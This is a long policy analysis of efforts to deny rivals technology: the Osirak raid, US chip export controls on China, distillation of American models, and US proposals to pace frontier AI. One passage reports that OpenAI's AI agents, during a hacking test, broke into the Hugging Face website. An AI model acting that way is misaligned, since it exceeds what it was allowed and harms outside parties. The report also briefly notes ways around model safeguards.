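In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor was poorly suited to that, and France could have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reassess the attack 30 years later. She found that it triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower method, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The programme was badly run, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability.

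After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and as much money to the nuclear programme, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article calls this a "preventive war paradox", the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Iraq started a centrifuge programme in 1987 and, with help from several German engineers, tested a machine just before the Gulf War of 1991. The war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear effort.

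Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Saddam was also interested in nuclear weapons before 1981 and might have started a serious programme anyway. But Israel could not have planned on him invading Kuwait, which led to the Gulf War. If he had not invaded, the raid might well have led to an Iraqi bomb sooner than leaving the reactor alone would have.

### When denial stops, delays or provokes

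Attacks on nuclear facilities do not always provoke a larger effort. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had depended on foreigners for the design and had far fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq. Libya had a similar weakness, since it had bought most of its centrifuge equipment and struggled to use it. Denial can end a programme when the country has bought its technology and cannot easily replace it, or when the country relies on the objecting state to protect it.

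Pakistan and Iran had more people who could learn to make what they could not buy. Secrecy and export controls delayed both countries, probably by years, and Stuxnet may have delayed Iran by up to two more. Such measures are most useful when a government uses the time they gain. Sanctions and sabotage had helped to slow Iran's programme before the 2015 agreement froze it, but most of that gain disappeared after the agreement collapsed.

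An attack is most likely to backfire when it destroys buildings but leaves the government in power, with skilled scientists and a stronger reason to want a bomb. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can drive it underground, and that advanced states may respond by intensifying their work. Iran fits this description better than Syria did. Outsiders do not know whether the attacks have made Iran's leaders decide to build a bomb, and with no inspectors at the sites, finding out might take a long time.

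Military strikes are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so the evidence on them is thin. No strike has stopped a rival as strong as those in most technology races. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping, but decided the risks were too great. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

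## US limits on China's access to AI chips and models

The United States cannot use air strikes against China as it did against Iran, so it relies on trade rules to hold back Chinese AI. Since 2022 it has limited the chips that Chinese companies can buy to train and run AI models, as well as the machines that make such chips. In 2026 it also limited the computing power that those companies can rent abroad, and it barred all foreigners from two American models for 18 days.

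### Four years of chip rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips without a licence. The rule covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, slowed the data exchange on its chips and sold the altered versions in China as the A800 and H800. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim says these chips enabled the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025.

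BIS extended the ban to the altered chips in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which was much less powerful but still good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which halted sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it approved sales of the far more powerful H200. But 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, reports that the Chinese government told AI companies not to buy the H200 yet, to protect China's own chip industry.

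The limits on chipmaking equipment have been steadier. The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019. In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to Heim, news of that ban had leaked in July, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile enough memory for the next few years. He also says some companies on a US blacklist got around the equipment rules by building physical bridges to neighbouring, unlisted factories.

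The rules also had a large gap until November 2026. The 2023 version barred companies from shipping advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of American AI chips because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

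BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the compute of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to the four Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports.

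BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, although it had given them little reason to think so. Data centres that already do it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the US government's new name for AI.)

### Why chips are easier to control than centrifuges

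According to Kemp, ordinary manufacturing was good enough to produce a basic centrifuge by the 1980s. Advanced chips are much harder to make. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for fast memory. All these companies are American or based in countries that depend on the United States for protection. US law also covers many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

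China can still make decent chips with older machines, but only in small numbers. 80,000 Hours puts American output of AI computing power at about 50 times China's and attributes most of the difference to export controls. That probably overstates their effect, since Nvidia and TSMC were well ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022. The controls clearly limited China's supply of memory chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of the AI chips it produced in 2026. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

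A control that depends on a few companies fails badly when one of them is careless. In 2024 TSMC turned out to have made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a Chinese front company. Heim estimates the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, far more than smugglers had brought in.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made compute

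Smugglers have relabelled Nvidia's chips with an invented brand to get them past customs. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. But enforcement can make a difference. Malaysia began to require export permits after the United States threatened to restrict its chip supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. In 2026 Chinese companies also legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fall just below the limits.

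China got more compute by renting chips than by smuggling them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it, without bringing any chips into China.

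80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. This shows that the controls have let many chips through, but also that China still depends on them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that China could not make its own AI chips quickly enough to matter by 2027. Huawei's best chips had relied on TSMC, and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace TSMC, was still well behind it.

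The November rule seems to have had some immediate effects. Nvidia told its partners to stop supplying servers to four South-East Asian countries, and the Beijing company Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for access to advanced chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which summarises other news reports. Moonshot is now looking for compute in Europe, but the rule applies there too, so it will need a supplier that has a licence, stays under the limit or ignores the law.

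### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, so this does not contradict Epoch's figure.

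According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off.

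Epoch dates models by their public release. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Its author personally estimates that this adds about two months to the lead.

A seven-month gap means that today's best Chinese models resemble the American models of seven months ago, but China may need more or less time than that to match today's best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. On an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in how the company calculates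 its index.

### What a 16-fold advantage should be worth

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimated that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It also estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

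80,000 Hours compares that recovery to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. All these figures fit a simple formula in which each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

| Compute ratio | Number of doublings | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.5 months |
| 9 | 3.2 | 10.3 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.8 months |
| 16 | 4 | 13 months |

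Sources disagree about what the 16-fold ratio compares. ChinaTalk applies it to leading laboratories, and 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries as a whole. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an older essay, puts the national ratio at about ten and says the American advantage was growing. A national ratio could well be lower than one between laboratories, because it includes chips that no leading laboratory can use and because China may have spread its chips over more owners. With a ratio of nine or ten, the formula gives a lead of ten or eleven months. Distillation and all other forms of catching up would then have to account for only three or four months, about half of what IFP attributes to distillation alone.

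The conversion from compute to time is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would equal a lead of 14 to 29 months. IFP's ratio also includes compute that laboratories do not use to build models. American companies have far more customers and need many of their chips to serve them, so their advantage in training and research may be smaller than 16-fold.

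The estimate for distillation has the weakest support. ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce and mentions DeepSeek's published experiments. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one made by the same company, but it is much less clear how many months a leading laboratory gains by querying a competitor's model.

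Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a gap close to the one Epoch measured, which makes IFP's estimate look more secure than it is. The calculation omits other advantages Chinese companies have. ChinaTalk lists several under the name *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A company a few months behind can copy published methods, buy training materials after the price has fallen, and steal secrets. If drafting is worth more than 6.5 months in total, as ChinaTalk suspects, either the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months or the true gap is smaller than it appears.

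In analyzing whether laboratories with little compute can keep up, Epoch AI gives examples of how quickly knowledge spreads. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But Epoch thinks the spread of knowledge probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

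Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but it is especially useful to a company that is behind. American laboratories now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that work. A competitor that trains its model on the finished answers can skip much of this trial and error.

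In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude, its family of models. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that the disclosure covered more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on coding. In September Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba. Some of the increase since February may be due to better detection.

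American security agencies made similar accusations that month and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice. China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Not all the evidence comes from American companies or officials. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that distilling American models had become common in Chinese industry. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* adds that much of this work produces small models for uses such as manufacturing, so it is weak evidence of how the best Chinese models catch up.

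Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning because it is the most useful material for training another model. They also use software to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude refuses to answer, so distillers pay for failed attempts. It says these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent and might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning 54 per cent of the time and now do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

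Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these figures, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects. It expects people to get around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning helps least with coding, because customers can still see the code and the steps the model took, and can test whether the code works.

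Some researchers think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a model a good start in learning to reason but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed". Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations.

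The strongest evidence against the sceptics is that Chinese companies slowed down after the safeguards improved. The Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An anonymous source familiar with the company partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, though large models are often late for other reasons. Zhipu also released a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

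### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep it and the more capable Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Fortune (2026). A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic complied by suspending access to both models for everyone.

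The order followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. White House officials were also worried about China's access to Mythos 5, RANE (2026) reports. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position. The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments. The restriction had lasted 18 days. Access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

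The order is unlikely to have held China back. Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese-controlled companies, and anyone could still use its older models through an intermediary. Most of the burden fell on American and allied customers. Like the Dutch licence for the bird flu paper, the order was meant to keep knowledge from foreigners but mainly restrained work at home. In November BIS also rescinded its only general control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so no one had ever enforced it.

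### The cases for and against the controls

Supporters argue that the United States leads because it has more compute, partly as a result of the controls. CFR, an American think tank, credits the controls with helping to produce the seven-month lead. Anthropic makes a similar argument in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, though it also gains commercially if its Chinese competitors are weaker. The controls have cost American chip companies less than they might have, because demand exceeds supply and another buyer usually takes the chips that China cannot buy. Amazon says it will not have enough compute to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027.

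Heim expected Chinese companies to match individual American models, because export controls do little to prevent one training run. The controls do more to limit how many models a country can develop and how many people can use them. DeepSeek's V4 fits this description, as CFR notes that DeepSeek lacked the compute to serve the model to large numbers of customers.

Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to become self-reliant. ITIF (2024), another American think tank, called them counterproductive for this reason. It wrote before the United States restricted memory and rented compute, but later events partly support its view. DeepSeek and Zhipu are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese chips. Brookings finds that Chinese laboratories work harder than American ones at making models efficient, largely because they have to. Beijing even discouraged companies from buying the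 H200, which is the strongest sign of the push for self-reliance because it shows that Beijing was willing to slow its own laboratories to build up a domestic chip industry.

However, China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would probably have subsidised one without the controls. The controls gave Huawei a protected market, but they also cut it off from TSMC's factories and from the best chipmaking machines and memory. So far, they have probably increased China's determination to make its own chips more than they have increased its output.

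Another objection is that frontier models may be the wrong thing to measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China gains an advantage by using AI throughout its factories, which produces data that nobody else has. Open-weight models need less compute to run than to train, so even a successful limit on training compute might not prevent China from gaining this advantage.

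### What would settle the argument in 2027

If the controls work, Chinese companies should release flagship models less often in 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter or later. The average gap measured by Epoch should also rise from seven months towards nine or more. Chan told VOA that limits on distillation are likely to affect smaller updates first, while limits on rented compute will do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models. The effect of the November rule may therefore not be visible until the spring or summer.

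If the controls fail, Chinese companies should release large models close to schedule after training them mostly on Huawei's chips, and the gap with US models should stay at about six or seven months. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. He expects results to differ between companies because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than others.

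One impressive Chinese model would not prove the critics right, because Heim's argument allows for it. Stronger evidence would be several companies producing such models and being able to serve them to many customers. BIS could make this evidence harder to interpret by granting many of the licences that data centres must request by February. Chinese companies would then keep their rented compute because the US government allowed it, so their progress would be little evidence of whether the United States could have denied them that compute.

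Even a larger lead over China might not satisfy American officials. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

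## Slowing frontier AI development in the United States

By December 2026 the United States had spent four years imposing binding limits on China's AI industry but had set none on how fast its own companies could improve their models. Some of those companies had begun to slow themselves down, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for common rules. People in this debate call a deliberate slowdown *pacing*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. By that definition, a rule that only delays a model's release is not pacing, because the company can keep improving the model in private.

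### What governments had done

The federal government's main measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three without slowing its training of more capable models.

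U.S. states have led AI regulation, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but they have mostly regulated what companies disclose. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how quickly they train models. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that lawmakers should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such proposals may do better after the midterm elections, which went badly for the Republicans.

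Trump has repeatedly refused to slow the industry. In September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he concedes that the technology has "some bad elements". On 20 November he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails", which KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls a new position for him. He did not explain what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

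The announcement followed two months of diplomacy. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. CBS News reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. On 19 November the two presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and Bessent stressed that it would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

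The Chinese account is just as general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side's account mentions the speed of development. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

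China's own rules also deal mainly with products. Since August 2023, companies have had to register many chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, but research that stays inside a company is exempt. Beijing's advice not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips probably did more to slow Chinese laboratories, although it was meant to help Chinese chipmakers.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies renting chips abroad, the newest restriction on Chinese AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also leads the talks with China on AI dangers.

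The US government had far more power over the pace of American AI development than it was willing to use. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That order used export law and concerned who could use the models, so a limit on training would probably need a new act of Congress. Congress can pass one without China's consent, but by December it had not.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did themselves

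OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Parrack estimates that forced pauses, failed training runs and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by between weeks and months.

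Anthropic has slowed down without an accident prompting it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of text. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's *alignment*, which is how reliably it does what people intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as part of a broader effort to slow down enough to build AI safely.

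UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. It continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei admits will offset some of the delay. He says the company will wait longer if security is not good enough by January.

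Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable, but may use it for research on safety, security and alignment.

These steps went beyond Anthropic's position earlier in the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that the company had argued a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. By November it was acting alone, but only for a matter of weeks. Lotz quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down by itself will be overtaken by an American competitor well before a Chinese one. A federal law would remove that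 problem by slowing all the American companies together.

### The difficulty of checking a company's pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the delay happened. No outsider saw the original date in November, and none will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue.

There is some independent reason to believe the company. It had already told investors, in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

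The 14-day wait is harder to check than the delay. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so an inspector inside the company could see whether a run had started. To check the wait, the inspector would have to know what researchers were using the new model for and whether each project was about safety. Many projects could serve both safety and AI development. A better way to monitor a model, for example, may also show researchers how to improve it.

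Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained about 80 per cent of the increase. Outsiders can therefore measure the pace of progress at least roughly. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the result on trust.

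The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies are giving them less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company determined to evade them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.

### Amodei's proposed law and OpenAI's reply

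In his first essay, in September, Amodei argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to combine restraint at home with denying technology to China. Companies would admit evaluators. Governments and industry would agree on a pace, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely.

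In November he proposed a federal law. Its most specific limit on pace is a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models design their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. Today's models cannot do this, but they already speed up the work of human researchers. During the wait after each major advance, researchers would have to keep using an older, less capable model.

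He also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, either before release or while the company is still training it or using it internally. States could pass stricter laws. Anthropic had been proposing something weaker in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The danger would have had to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy official soon said the company would revise that part.

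Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a computer model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how long each measure would delay more advanced AI. The figures are medians, and the estimates for the legal wait in particular have a wide range.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
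| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, if kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, if kept up as AI speeds up its own development | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

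Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, but it is still far below six weeks, probably because pretraining is now a small part of the work. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. Researchers can continue their other work while pretraining is delayed, so Anthropic's next model may well arrive weeks late without delaying dangerous capabilities by nearly as much.

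The estimates for the legal wait are more likely to be too high. Lifland assumed it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models, and by December he had named no bill or sponsor. Companies might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that each fell just short of "significantly" better.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The proposal called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability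 thresholds.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under its proposal, companies could pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor what their models were doing. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it may miss much of what models gain after pretraining, when they learn by trying to solve problems, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

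OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted or how much it hurt the company's competitive position. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's proposal has no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

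The two companies' proposals would slow development in different ways. A threshold might cause no delay if a company already had good safeguards, or a very long one if nobody knew how to build them. Someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is too immature to prevent disputes. A fixed wait needs less judgement, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has made the model safe. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for research.

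### How much speed the United States could give up

In an analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because researchers often have to see one result before they can choose the next experiment, so doubling the number of experiments does not halve the time needed to reach a result.

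The simplest formula that fits his two figures is

relative research speed = (relative compute)^0.51

which is close to a square root. A laboratory that halved its research compute would keep about 70 per cent of its speed. If it began with Parrack's advantage, it would still be about a third faster than the Chinese laboratory. It could slow to two-thirds of its original speed by giving up about 55 per cent of its research compute, and it could then use those chips for safety work or for customers.

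Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China and argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months. Suppose China used half its compute for research and the United States used only the same amount. For each unit of compute China has, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the armed forces, and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. On Parrack's argument, the United States can therefore restrain AI development at home, but only while it keeps its advantage in chips, which export controls help to preserve.

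The American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, although it should have grown quickly if American laboratories really do research nearly twice as fast. Drafting could explain why it hasn't. If a Chinese laboratory working alone would move at 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, of American speed, drafting would have to supply the other 47 per cent for it to keep up. The true share could be lower, because Chinese laboratories may be more efficient than this calculation assumes.

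ChinaTalk argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to copy. Limits on American research would therefore reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the United States begins seven months ahead, both countries have been advancing at the same speed, and the United States then slows to two-thirds speed for a year. It makes eight months of progress at the old rate. If China continues at full speed, it makes twelve months of progress, and the lead shrinks from seven months to three. If half of China's speed depends on the leader's, China slows to five-sixths of its old speed and makes ten months of progress. The lead is then five months. In general,

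remaining lead = starting lead − months × (1 − v) × (1 − d)

where v is the American speed as a share of its old speed, and d is the share of China's speed that depends on the American one.

| American speed for a year | Lead if China's speed is unchanged | Lead if half of China's speed depends on the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| Two-thirds | 3 months | 5 months |
| Half | 1 month | 4 months |
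| Complete halt | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |

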